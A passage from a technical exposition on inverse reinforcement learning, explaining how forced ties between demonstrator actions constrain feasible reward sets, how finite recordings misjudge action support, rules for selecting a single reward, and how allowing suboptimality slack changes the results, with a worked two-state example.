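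The occupancy polytope is slightly different because it doesn't have full dimension. The quadrilateral is a two-dimensional piece of a four-dimensional space. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) notes that, in such cases, every objective perpendicular to the piece remains feasible. For occupancy measures, these objectives are the shaping terms, which include constant rewards. Full support therefore leaves |S| dimensions of feasible rewards, one for each state, instead of none, but all of them are uninformative.

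A common defence against uninformative rewards fails when the demonstrator has full support. To exclude constant rewards, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the gaps to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. This works well when the demonstrator leaves some actions unused, since the gaps for those actions can add up to 1. But if the demonstrator is exactly optimal and has full support, every gap has to be zero, so no reward can meet the requirement.

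Even a single tie gives the feasible set zero volume, because it confines the rewards to a slice of the space with one dimension fewer. In the example, a deterministic demonstrator leaves a four-dimensional region, inside which all four rewards can change slightly and remain feasible. After one tie, almost every small change makes either "stay" or "go" strictly better.

If an observer's prior over rewards has a density, it gives zero probability to a tie between two different corners of the polytope. An exactly optimal agent whose reward came from this prior would almost surely have just one optimal occupancy measure. Together, the prior and the assumption of exact optimality therefore rule out behaviour that forces a tie. To explain such behaviour, the observer needs either to use a prior that gives exact ties positive probability, perhaps because two routes really are identical, or to drop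 the assumption of exact optimality.

### Ties on feature weights

In larger problems, observers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, r(s,a) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s,a), and look for the weights rather than a separate reward for each state-action pair. Ties are more damaging in this setting because there are fewer unknowns that can be adjusted to satisfy them.

When the demonstrator uses two actions in the same state, their tie gives one linear equation for the weights. Each action has a total for every feature, which is the discounted amount that accumulates if the agent takes that action and then follows the demonstrator's policy. The action's value is the weighted sum of these totals. Since the two values are equal, the weighted sum of the differences between the two actions' totals must be zero. If m of these equations are independent, the weights that satisfy them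 form a space of k − m dimensions. When m reaches k, the only solution is to set all the weights to zero.

In the two-state example, suppose the reward depends only on the state, with weight w₁ for each step at X and w₂ for each step at Y. Staying at X once and then following the demonstrator's policy gives a discounted total of 1.8 steps at X and 0.2 at Y. Going gives 1 step at X and 1 at Y. The tie is therefore 1.8w₁ + 0.2w₂ = w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to w₁ = w₂, so only constant rewards remain. Full support caused the same loss earlier, but here the demonstrator varies its actions in only one of the two states.

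Suppose instead that the observer is sure only Y matters and fixes w₁ at zero. The tie then forces w₂ = 0, so one trip in four would lead the observer to conclude that the demonstrator places no value on being at Y. The three-to-one split doesn't affect this result, which comes from combining a restricted reward with exact optimality. A zero weight in such a model is better evidence that the model is wrong than that the demonstrator is indifferent.

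A constant reward satisfies every tie, so it remains a solution if the features can express it. If they can't, the ties can rule out every reward except zero. A demonstrator that used two actions in each of ten visited states could force up to ten independent ties, enough to eliminate ten feature weights.

Linear rewards can also be forced to zero without any ties. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that the zero reward can be the only feasible one when no weighting of the features separates the demonstrator's actions from the ones it doesn't use. The simplest case is a single decision with three actions, whose one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1. If the demonstrator always takes the middle action, a positive weight makes the action at 1 better and a negative weight makes the action at −1 better. Only a weight of zero makes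 the middle action optimal, even though the demonstrator is deterministic. An observer who finds that all the weights are zero should therefore check whether ties or badly chosen features are responsible.

### States the demonstrator never reaches

So far the demonstrator has visited both states, so it made no difference whether "optimal" meant optimal from the starting distribution or optimal in every state. When some states are unreachable, the two meanings differ and force different ties.

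If the process in the example always starts at Y and the policy is unchanged, the demonstrator stays at Y forever and never sees X. If the observer requires optimality in every state, the policy's three-to-one split at X still forces a tie, so r(X,go) must equal 2r(X,stay) − r(Y,stay). If the observer requires only the best return from the start, no tie is forced, because the occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope. With rewards of 1 for staying at X and 2 for staying at Y, the reward for "go" could then be 2 instead of 0, provided that the reward for "back" is at most 2. Going would be strictly better than staying at X, so the demonstrator's policy would be wrong there, but its return would not suffer because it never reaches X.

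In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues compare the two definitions for a deterministic demonstrator. Every reward that makes the policy optimal in all states also makes it optimal from the start, so the feasible set under the first definition is a subset of the one under the second. The two sets are equal when the demonstrator reaches every state. Otherwise, optimality from the start requires only that the demonstrator could not earn more reward by acting differently from any state it visits, including by entering states it does not visit. *Reward Compatibility* notes that the earlier papers on feasible sets use the narrower definition, which requires knowing the demonstrator's policy in every state.

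The definition based on the starting distribution is safer for an observer who has only recorded behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues argue that recordings can't determine the narrower set unless they cover every state, and missing data can also distort the result. The estimator that Metelli and colleagues use gives all actions equal probability in a state with no data. This is harmless in their setting because the observer can ask what the demonstrator would do in any state. But if the recordings were fixed and the definition required optimality in every state, the same default would force all actions to tie in every state the demonstrator never visited.

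## Estimating which actions the demonstrator uses

So far we have assumed that the observer knows which actions the demonstrator uses. In practice, the observer must decide from recordings whether each action's probability is zero or positive. Forced ties depend only on this property of the policy, but a finite sample is a poor way to determine it. An action with a probability of one in ten thousand will usually be missing from a few hundred visits to a state, as an action with zero probability would be, even though only the first forces a tie.

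### Slips and missed actions

Suppose a demonstrator strictly prefers the left road but takes the right one by accident one time in a hundred. In 500 visits to the fork, the probability of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. An observer who counts every recorded action as used will then infer a false tie, concluding that the two roads are worth the same.

Suppose another demonstrator really is indifferent between the roads but takes the right one only 5% of the time. The probability that it never takes the right road in 50 visits is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. In that case, the observer treats the right road as an unused action and misses a real tie.

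| Visits | 1% slip appears at least once | 5% action never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 99.3% | less than 1 in 100 billion |

More data therefore fixes lost ties but makes false ties nearly certain. The counting is correct, since the slip has a positive probability and a larger sample reveals it. The error comes from assuming that a demonstrator takes only optimal actions, and no amount of data from the same demonstrator will correct that assumption.

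Spreading the visits over many states doesn't help either. A demonstrator with a 1% slip rate who visits each of ten states 50 times still has 500 chances to slip, and on average about four of the ten states end up with a false tie.

Leaving out an action that the demonstrator uses turns an equality into an inequality, so the feasible set grows and still contains the true reward. The omission still matters if the observer then picks a single reward that strictly penalises actions classed as unused, because that reward will make the 5% action look worse than it is. Including an action taken only by mistake turns an inequality into an equality, which excludes the true reward from the set if the action really was worse.

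### How far the feasible set can move

In their 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues bound the damage from estimation errors in a process with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between −1 and 1. They measure the distance between two rewards by the largest difference in any single entry. To compare two feasible sets, they take each reward in either set, find the nearest reward in the other set, and use the worst case (this is the Hausdorff distance). The distance between the true feasible set and the estimated one is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states s, actions a and steps h, of

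(H − h + 1) × (m(s,a,h) + u(s,a,h)).

Here u is the total absolute error in the estimated transition probabilities. The term m is 1 if exactly one of the true and estimated policies gives the action positive probability, and 0 otherwise. The multiplier H − h + 1 is the number of steps left, including the current one.

With ten steps remaining and no errors in the estimated support, a transition error of 0.01 gives ρ = 0.1 and a bound of about 0.18. Reducing the error to 0.001 reduces the bound to about 0.02. But one wrong entry in the support, which a single stray action can cause, makes both ρ and the bound at least 1. The theorem then guarantees nothing, because any two feasible sets are at most 1 apart. The zero reward belongs to both sets, and every permitted reward is within 1 of it.

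Metelli and colleagues also construct a case in which the sets really are that far apart, so a loose proof isn't the cause. In one state, every action leads to the same place. One demonstrator always takes action a₀ there, and another takes a second action a* with small probability. A reward of 1 for a₀ and −1 for a* is consistent with the first demonstrator's behavior. The second demonstrator's behavior requires the two rewards to be equal, and the nearest equal pair is 0 and 0, at a distance of 1, however rare a* is.

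In the two-state example, where the reward for staying is 1 at X and 2 at Y, the forced reward for "go" rises only from 0 to 0.02 if the observer wrongly believes that "go" fails one time in fifty and leaves the demonstrator at X. But a single recorded trip back from Y completely determines the reward for "back".

Restricting the rewards can also make the feasible set change abruptly under small transition errors. Metelli and colleagues show this for three common restrictions. If rewards may depend only on the state, an error in the transitions can reverse which of two outcomes the demonstrator's action makes more likely, and so reverse the inferred ranking of those outcomes. The feasible sets with and without the error are then a distance of 1 apart, however small the error. Requiring the same reward function at every step can produce a distance of at least 1/4. Requiring every unused action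 to be worse by a fixed margin can leave no feasible rewards.

### The smallest action probability

Since no sample can prove that a probability is zero, sample-size guarantees need an assumption. Metelli and colleagues assume a known constant π_min such that every action the demonstrator uses has at least that probability. Such an action is missing from n visits with probability at most (1 − π_min)ⁿ. To keep this below a failure probability δ, the observer needs

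n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − π_min)),

which is roughly ln(1/δ)/π_min when π_min is small. For a 1% chance of failure, this comes to 90 visits if π_min is 5%, 459 if it is 1%, and 4,603 if it is 0.1%. These figures are for one action in one state, and covering every action in every state takes somewhat more.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. As π_min approaches zero, the number of samples needed to learn the feasible set goes to infinity. If the observer knows that the demonstrator is deterministic and can query it in any state, one query per state (and per step, if the policy changes over time) is enough. That can still be too many, since Lazzati and colleagues show that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of states, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

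The formula for n doesn't include the observer's desired accuracy, because an estimated support is either right or wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, a 2024 paper that adds data from weaker demonstrators, reuses this argument when its optimal demonstrator is stochastic, and its sample size depends on π_min in the same way.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) obtains a milder dependence on π_min for fixed recordings. If the observer accepts an error of α, the sample size has a main term proportional to 1/α² and a smaller one proportional to 1/(π_min α). The paper averages errors over the states that a chosen policy visits, so errors in rarely visited states count for little. If the chosen policy is the demonstrator's own, π_min disappears from the guarantee. This is useful for reproducing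 the demonstrator's return but of little use for judging a tie, because an action that the demonstrator takes once in a million visits barely affects an average over the demonstrator's own behaviour, whether or not the observer has its value right.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses d_min, the smallest positive entry of the demonstrator's occupancy measure. It compares the demonstrator with policies whose occupancy of any state-action pair is at most B times the demonstrator's, and the error in its guarantee grows in proportion to B. Setting B to 1/d_min gives the widest comparison. The number of recordings then grows as 1/(d_min² α²), so halving d_min quadruples it. In the two-state example, d_min is 0.1, the occupancy of going from X, so B is 10.

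The two minimums are related by

d_min ≥ (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) π_min,

where s′ is the state in which the smallest occupancy occurs. This only helps if the process can start in s′. The traveller's smallest positive occupancy is 9/49, for walking back from the inn, which she always does once she is there. She never starts at the inn, so μ₀ is zero and the inequality gives no information. A deterministic demonstrator has a π_min of 1 and can still have a minute d_min, if it passes through some state very rarely.

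Rare actions are also a problem for models in which every action has positive probability. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such a model for several interacting agents and again keeps the smallest probability away from zero, because its estimates involve logarithms of action probabilities.

One way to avoid needing π_min is to collect different data. Zhao and colleagues give a guarantee of this kind for an observer who can learn, for each recorded action, whether the demonstrator ever uses it. With a human demonstrator, this would mean asking "would you ever choose this?", and the answer might also reveal that a recorded action was a mistake.

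### What the recordings leave out

Fixed recordings contain no transitions for actions that nobody took. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues show that the feasible set then can't be learned exactly, because it depends on where those actions lead. They instead estimate an inner set of rewards that fit under every possible completion of the missing transitions, and an outer set of rewards that fit under at least one.

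In the two-state example, suppose the observer has never seen "back" and doesn't know where it leads. Staying at X and Y still gives rewards of 1 and 2. If "back" leads to X, its reward can be up to 3. If it leaves the demonstrator at Y, its reward can be at most 2, or the demonstrator would do better by taking it. The inner set therefore allows rewards for "back" only up to 2, while the outer set allows them up to 3. Lazzati and colleagues prove more generally that when the only data are recordings of a deterministic demonstrator, no reward in the inner set can give an unused action a higher immediate reward than the demonstrator's action in the same state. They consider this a serious restriction because it brings inverse reinforcement learning close to copying the demonstrator.

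Missing transitions make the inequalities for unused actions less precise but do not affect the equations for forced ties. Those equations involve only the actions the demonstrator uses and the states those actions lead to, and long enough recordings cover both.

Defaults for missing data can do more harm. In their linear programming framework, Kim and colleagues set the reward to zero for every state-action pair absent from the data. If a single repeated decision has two actions and the demonstrator always takes the first, their constraints allow that action a reward of −1, because the data contain no alternative to compare it with. The second action gets 0 by default, so under this reward the demonstrator takes the worse action every time. Their guarantee for B = 1/d_min can only hold for policies that keep to pairs the demonstrator uses, though they describe it as covering all policies,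 because they divide by the demonstrator's occupancy and drop the pairs where it is zero.

Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of each state-action pair, with a smaller penalty for pairs that appear more often. With high probability, this keeps the estimated reward from exceeding the true one. The penalty also breaks ties. If the demonstrator uses two equally good actions, the one that appears less often will usually get the larger penalty and look worse only because there is less data on it.

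The algorithms in *Offline Inverse RL* assume a deterministic demonstrator and take any one recorded action in each state as its policy. Given recordings of a demonstrator that varies its actions, they would produce no ties, and the result would depend on which recorded action they picked.

### Choosing a rule

An observer who wants to decide which actions count as used has three obvious options. Taking raw counts means including every action that appears. A frequency threshold includes only actions above a certain share of the visits. A confidence rule calculates a lower and an upper bound on each action's probability, and includes the action if the lower bound is above some allowance for slips, excludes it if the upper bound is below that allowance, and otherwise leaves it undecided. (Testing against zero would be pointless, since a single appearance already proves that the probability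 is positive.)

The table applies these rules to the 1% slip and the 5% action. The threshold and the slip allowance are both 3%, and each bound is at 95% confidence.

| Rule | Visits | Slip counted as used | 5% action counted as unused | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 50 | 39.5% | 7.7% | never |
| Raw counts | 500 | 99.3% | under 0.1% | never |
| Threshold | 50 | 8.9% | 27.9% | never |
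| Threshold | 500 | under 0.1% | 1.1% | never |
| Confidence bounds | 50 | under 0.1% | never | slip: almost always; 5% action: 90% |
| Confidence bounds | 500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | slip: 7%; 5% action: 31% |

Raw counts are the right choice only if the demonstrator never takes an action by mistake. A threshold works well with 500 visits, but with 50 it misses more than a quarter of the real ties. The confidence rule misclassifies very few actions, but it leaves some undecided when there is too little data. For example, an action that never appeared in 50 visits could still have a probability of up to 5.8%. The observer can compute the feasible set twice, once counting the undecided actions as used and once as unused, and rely only on conclusions that hold in both cases.

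The 3% figure, like π_min, is an assumption about how rare a deliberate choice can be, and it has to come from outside the data. If a demonstrator is truly indifferent between the roads but takes the right one only 2% of the time, both the threshold and the confidence rule will miss the tie, given enough visits.

Metelli and colleagues use a narrower confidence rule. Their algorithm treats the support as unknown until every state has enough visits to make a missed action unlikely, and then treats the observed support as correct. This protects only against lost ties, because their model assumes that the demonstrator never slips and so every observed action is optimal.

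The observer can often detect a wrong support from the data. If the demonstrator's real choices all have probabilities of 5% or more, the list of used actions should stop growing after a hundred or so visits to each state. A list that keeps growing suggests slips, and as it approaches every action in every state, the feasible set shrinks to constant rewards and their shaped equivalents. The observer can measure this shrinkage by computing the largest possible difference in return between the demonstrator and a policy that acts at random, a calculation that Kim and colleagues propose for selecting a reward. In the two-state example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the largest difference is 0.75, and it falls to zero after one recorded trip back from Y.

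The observer can check for missed actions by splitting the recordings in half and fitting a reward to the first half. If that reward makes some action strictly worse, and the demonstrator takes that action in the second half, then either the first half lacks an action the demonstrator really chooses or the second half contains a slip. The observer can't tell which from the counts alone.

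## Choosing and using a reward with forced ties

A list of used actions leaves the observer with a set of feasible rewards, but a planning algorithm needs a single one. In the two-state example, suppose the observer picks a reward of 1 for staying at X, 0 for going, 2 for staying at Y and 0 for going back. Staying and going then tie at X, and the planner's choice between them depends on something unrelated to the demonstrator, such as which action comes first in the program or a rounding error. It may return "always stay", "go from X, stay at Y" or any mixture of the two. The reward doesn't encode the demonstrator's three-to-one split, so no planner can recover the split from it. An observer who needs the split has to keep a copy of the demonstrator's policy.

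Failing to reproduce the demonstrator's split between tied actions doesn't reduce the return if the tie is real, but can reduce it a lot if the tie is false. Suppose a demonstrator strictly prefers to stay at X, where going has an action gap of 1, but goes by mistake one time in a hundred. Its occupancy of (X, go) is about 0.005, so its mistakes reduce its return by about 0.005. An observer who treats these mistakes as choices infers a tie, and the planner may then return the policy that always goes. That policy's occupancy of (X, go) is 0.25, so it loses 0.25 in return, about fifty times as much as the demonstrator.

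### What a reward can single out

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterizes the sets of policies that can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward. Suppose each state has a non-empty set of permitted actions. The policies that use only permitted actions are then exactly the optimal policies for some reward, and every set of optimal policies has this form. The proof of the first half uses the 0 and −1 reward that picked out the minimal face, with permitted actions in place of used ones. The second half holds because all optimal policies share the same optimal action values, so the permitted actions in a state are the ones with the highest value.

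This description doesn't include how often each action is chosen. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No reward makes this the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes it optimal gives the three actions equal value, so "always rock" is optimal too. An observer who infers a reward from a skilled player's moves and optimises it may therefore end up with a program that plays rock every time.

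The description is correct only if policies must be optimal from every state, or if every policy reaches every state. Suppose walking back from the inn is worth 19/9. The traveller gets the maximum return if she mixes the two roads and walks from the inn, and also if she never goes to the inn but plans to ride from it. She gets less if she mixes the roads and then rides. Any list of permitted actions that allows the first two plans also allows the third, so no list fits the set of policies with the maximum return.

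### Combinations that nobody has shown

Because permitted actions combine freely across states, ties can include policies the demonstrator never used. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state example tosses a coin at the start of each run. On heads it stays in the same state for the whole run, and on tails it switches state at every step. Its occupancy measure is the average of the rows for "stay, stay" and "go, back" in the earlier table, which is 0.25 for each of the four state-action pairs. No entry is zero, so the measure lies in the interior of the quadrilateral, and all four deterministic policies tie, including "go, stay" and "stay, back", which the demonstrator never followed.

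The two policies it did follow are opposite corners of the quadrilateral, so the line between them runs through its interior. If they had differed in only one state, the line would have been an edge, and the tie would have stayed on that edge.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found the same obstacle in reward design. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, they asked whether a reward can make a chosen set of deterministic policies optimal and all others worse. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take each action in exactly one state. They compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. The coin-tossing demonstrator is the same case with the actions at Y relabelled.

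Another of their examples, also used by Skalse and Abate, is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Only four policies carry it out. If a walk can start in any cell of a three-by-three grid, a reward that makes all four optimal ties every direction in every cell. All 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies then become optimal, including those that wander aimlessly.

Abel and colleagues show that a suitable reward sometimes exists if the acceptable policies only have to beat the others and needn't tie. For example, if the only unacceptable policy in a problem with two states and two actions takes the second action in both states, lower rewards for that action will put the policy in last place. This doesn't work for XOR. In the two-state example, three quarters of "stay, stay" plus one quarter of "go, back" gives occupancies of 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. Half of "stay, back"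 plus half of "go, stay" gives the same four numbers. The two averages therefore have equal returns under every reward, which would be impossible if both policies in the first pair beat both in the second.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. The share with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike, as one would expect if ties spread by recombination. Their linear program finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. An observer can run it on the deterministic policies seen so far to check whether any reward that makes them all optimal must also make other policies optimal.

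In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) replaces the single reward with several, each with a minimum acceptable return. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum, and it doesn't have to maximise anything. Two rewards are enough for XOR. In the two-state example, "stay, stay" and "go, back" both have half their occupancy at X, while "go, stay" has a quarter there and "stay, back" has three quarters. If one reward is 1 at X with a minimum return of 0.4, and the other is −1 at X with a minimum of −0.6, only the two observed policies meet both minimums.

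Miura proves that several rewards can separate any set of deterministic policies from the remaining ones, provided that no accepted policy has the same occupancy measure as a rejected one. For policies in general, no rejected occupancy measure can be a weighted average of accepted ones. In the two-state example, an agent that picks each action at random has an occupancy of 0.25 for every state-action pair, the same as the coin-tosser's, so no number of rewards can accept both of the coin-tosser's policies and reject this agent.

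The minimums can't be combined into a single reward either. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward ranks policies by how many minimums they meet, unless the minimums don't distinguish between any policies. But Miura's model can fit any deterministic behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

### Rules for picking one reward

Most observers will keep a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing it. Without one, they may get a degenerate reward, such as a constant, which doesn't distinguish the demonstrator from anyone else. They may also get a reward with accidental ties between used and unused actions. The simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, makes such ties likely because it returns a corner of the region of allowed rewards, where many of the inequality constraints hold with equality.

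The most direct remedy is to choose a reward in the relative interior of the feasible set, which makes only the demonstrator's minimal face optimal. Averaging several feasible rewards often produces such a reward. The average is also feasible, and when the demonstrator visits every state, an unused action that has a positive gap under any of the rewards also has one under their average.

Kim and colleagues, in their 2024 linear programming paper, instead choose the feasible reward that maximises the difference in return between the demonstrator and a worse baseline policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. An exactly optimal demonstrator has no shortfall, so this difference is the baseline's own shortfall:

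r·(d_demonstrator − d_baseline) = Σ d_baseline(s,a) g(s,a).

Only actions that the baseline uses and the demonstrator doesn't can contribute to the difference. The rule therefore fails completely if the demonstrator is also uniform, because the difference is zero under every feasible reward. Kim and colleagues note that a uniform baseline is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions have the same expected reward. But a demonstrator that uses every action, even if it takes some of them rarely, forces that kind of equality, and no other baseline would help.

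Accidental ties can survive even when the difference is positive, because the rule maximises a weighted sum of gaps and may enlarge one gap by shrinking another to zero. For example, if the demonstrator always stays in both states, the baseline is "go from X, stay at Y", and rewards are limited to between −1 and 1, then the only maximiser assigns 1 to staying at X, −1 to going, 0 to staying at Y and −1 to going back. Going from X has a gap of 3, but going back from Y ties with staying there, so a planner may return a policy that always goes back. A uniform baseline can also leave an accidental tie. If 99 runs in 100 start at Y, the rule leaves "go" tied with "stay" at X.

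A third rule requires every unused action to have a gap of at least some margin δ. Kim and colleagues analyse this rule in their 2026 paper on imperfect demonstrators. When the demonstrator is exactly optimal, a policy that puts a share m of its occupancy on unused actions falls short of the optimum by at least δm. With a δ of 0.5, "stay at X, go back from Y" loses at least 0.125, because a quarter of its occupancy is on going back. The rule excludes accidental ties in every visited state, but δ has to suit the scale of the rewards. For the three-to-one demonstrator with rewards between −1 and 1, going back can have a gap of at most 3, so no reward satisfies the rule with a larger δ. The observer can maximise δ instead of guessing it. Abel and colleagues' program similarly maximises the smallest difference in return between the acceptable policies and those that differ from one of them by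 a single action.

Lazzati and Metelli use the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the feasible set. They show that counting every reward between −1 and 1 equally creates a bias towards some deterministic policies, because those policies are optimal for a larger volume of rewards than others. They therefore bound state values and action gaps instead. After rescaling, the centroid assigns 1 to the demonstrator's action in each state the demonstrator visits and 0 to all other actions in that state.

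They prove this for deterministic demonstrators, though their algorithm gives 1 to every action that appears in the recordings. The same reasoning applies to a stochastic demonstrator that visits every state. In the explicit form of a feasible reward, the state values are as often positive as negative and average to zero, while the gaps of unused actions average to a positive constant. The average reward is therefore 0 for used actions and −1 for unused ones, up to a constant and a change of scale. This reward creates no accidental ties in visited states.

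The next table shows the results of applying two of these rules to the three-to-one demonstrator, with a constant reward for comparison. Rewards in the second row must lie between −1 and 1.

| Reward | Stay at X | Go | Stay at Y | Back | Gap of "go" | Gap of "back" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest difference from uniform policy | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
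| Centroid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gap of "go" is zero in every row, and no other rule could change it, because a rule can only choose among feasible rewards and a forced tie holds for all of them. Both papers by Kim and colleagues allow the observer to add comparisons as constraints, for example that one recorded behaviour is better than another by at least a stated amount. Comparisons can eliminate degenerate rewards and accidental ties, but not forced ties. If someone reports that always staying at X is strictly better than going, no reward satisfies both that report and the exact optimality of the three-to-one demonstrator, so the observer has to give up one of the two.

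### Carrying a tie into a new environment

A forced tie makes the long-run values of actions equal, and those values depend on where the actions lead and how heavily later rewards are discounted. If either changes, the tie can break, and which action becomes better depends on which feasible reward the observer picked. The table compares three feasible rewards for the three-to-one demonstrator. Each cell gives two values starting from X, the first for always staying and the second for choosing "go" until the agent reaches Y and then staying there. In the third column, "go" fails half the time and leaves the agent at X. In the last column, the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

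| Rewards for stay at X, go, stay at Y, back | Original | "Go" fails half the time | Discount factor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2, 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1.33 | 2.5 and 3 |
| 2, 3, 1, −1 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4.67 | 5 and 4.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

All three rewards explain the original behaviour equally well. When "go" becomes unreliable, the first predicts that the demonstrator will always stay at X, the second that it will always go, and the third that it will remain indifferent. When the discount factor rises, the first two predictions swap.

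The explicit form of a feasible reward explains the disagreement. Write P′ and γ′ for the new transitions and discount factor, and keep v and g for the state values and gaps in the original environment. Potential shaping in the new environment, with φ = −v, turns the reward into an equivalent one:

Σ [γ′P′(s′|s,a) − γP(s′|s,a)] v(s′) − g(s,a), summed over next states s′.

If nothing has changed, the sum is zero and only the gaps remain. Otherwise the old state values contribute to the reward, although the original behaviour gave no information about them. With the new discount factor, each action gains 0.1 times the old value of the state it leads to. Under the first reward in the table, Y has value 4 and X has value 2, which favours going; under the second, these values are swapped, which favours staying.

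This ambiguity would exist even if the tie were real. A false tie adds an error that no choice among the feasible rewards can correct. Suppose the observer knows from some other source that staying gives 1 at X and 2 at Y, and that the true reward for going is −1. The demonstrator strictly prefers to stay at X and sometimes slips, but the observer assumes exact optimality and infers a reward of 0 for going. At a discount factor of 0.6, the inferred reward gives going a value of 3 against 2.5 for staying, and the observer predicts that the demonstrator will always go. Under the true reward, going is worth only 2. An observer who had treated the trips as mistakes would have concluded only that going gives at most 0, which leaves open the correct prediction. (A changed environment can also serve as a test of the tie.)

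Requiring a tie to hold in several environments severely restricts the reward. If the three-to-one demonstrator is indifferent at X under both discount factors, then going, staying at X and staying at Y must all give the same reward. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a set of acceptable policies has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that is suitable in all of them. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a common reward for a finite list of environments when one exists.

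The centroid (last row of the table) keeps its tie through both changes because averaging gives every used action the same immediate reward. The tie therefore isn't evidence that the demonstrator would be indifferent in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli show the resulting behaviour in simulations where the demonstrator moved right for a few steps on a ten-by-ten grid and then stopped. They then reversed the direction commands, so that "right" moved the agent left, and optimised the centroid in the new grid. Under the resulting policy, the agent tried to replay the demonstrator's commands, even though those commands now led somewhere else.

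## Allowing a margin of suboptimality

Every forced tie depends on the demonstrator losing nothing at all, which few people or programs manage. The simplest repair keeps the feasible set but lets the demonstrator's return fall short of the best possible return by up to a slack ε. A reward is then feasible if

(1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − r·d ≤ ε,

The left side is the demonstrator's loss. The derivation of the forced tie showed that it equals the sum of the action gaps weighted by occupancy, so the condition becomes

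Σ d(s,a) g(s,a) ≤ ε, summed over all pairs.

The occupancies add up to 1, so the demonstrator's loss is the average gap of the actions it takes. No term in the sum is negative, so no term can exceed ε, and every action the demonstrator uses satisfies

g(s,a) ≤ ε/d(s,a).

If ε is zero, the gap is zero and the actions must tie again. With any positive ε, two actions used in the same state can have different values, and the bound is tighter for the action with the larger occupancy. So the three-to-one split, which had no effect under exact optimality, now helps determine which rewards are feasible.

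### What the slack admits

In the two-state example, the demonstrator's occupancy at X is 0.3 for "stay" and 0.1 for "go". With ε = 0.02, "go" can be worse than "stay" by up to 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and "stay" can be worse than "go" by up to 0.02/0.3 ≈ 0.067.

Suppose the reward for "go" is −0.2 and the others are as before: 1 for staying at X, 2 for staying at Y and 0 for going back. Going has a value of −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, against 2 for staying. The best return is still 1.5, and the demonstrator's is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.48. The demonstrator falls short by 0.02, so exact optimality excludes this reward, and 0.02 is the smallest slack that admits it. The next table gives the feasible range of the reward for "go" with the other three rewards fixed.

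| Slack | Lowest reward for "go" | Highest reward for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | −0.05 | 0.033 |
| 0.02 | −0.2 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.667 |

(With a slack of 0.02, the highest reward is 0.133, twice the largest gap for "stay". An agent that stays for one step before going still collects the reward for going, at half its value, so it loses only the other half.)

The data still don't determine which action is better. Every reward that was feasible without slack remains feasible, including those that make the two actions equal, and the slack adds rewards that favour either action. The range extends further in the direction that favours "stay", but its width reflects how large a mistake the demonstrator could make within the margin, not how likely each reward is.

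Slack also prevents the collapse that rare actions cause. Under exact optimality, a demonstrator that goes back from Y once in a thousand visits has to be indifferent between all actions everywhere. Its occupancy of (Y, back) is about 0.0006. With the rewards 1, 0, 2 and 0, going back has a gap of 3, so these trips add about 0.0018 to the demonstrator's suboptimality, and a slack of 0.002 is enough to admit that reward.

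The bound on any single gap is weak in large problems. If a demonstrator visits 400 states equally often and splits its choices evenly between two actions in each, every state-action pair it uses has an occupancy of 0.00125. A slack of 0.02 then allows a gap of 16 in any one state, if the rewards are large enough to produce it. The slack limits the average gap over the whole process, so an observer interested in one particular tie may learn almost nothing about it.

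### The scale of the reward

A slack of 0.02 is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every loss by ten, and dividing it by a large enough number brings any demonstrator within any positive slack. Suppose a reward is positive for going back from Y and zero for everything else. The best policy switches state at every step, which gives "back" an occupancy of 0.5, while the three-to-one demonstrator never goes back. The demonstrator therefore loses 0.5 if the value of going back is 1, but only 0.02 if the value is 0.04. The smaller reward is feasible with a slack of 0.02, even though the demonstrator never takes the only action it rewards.

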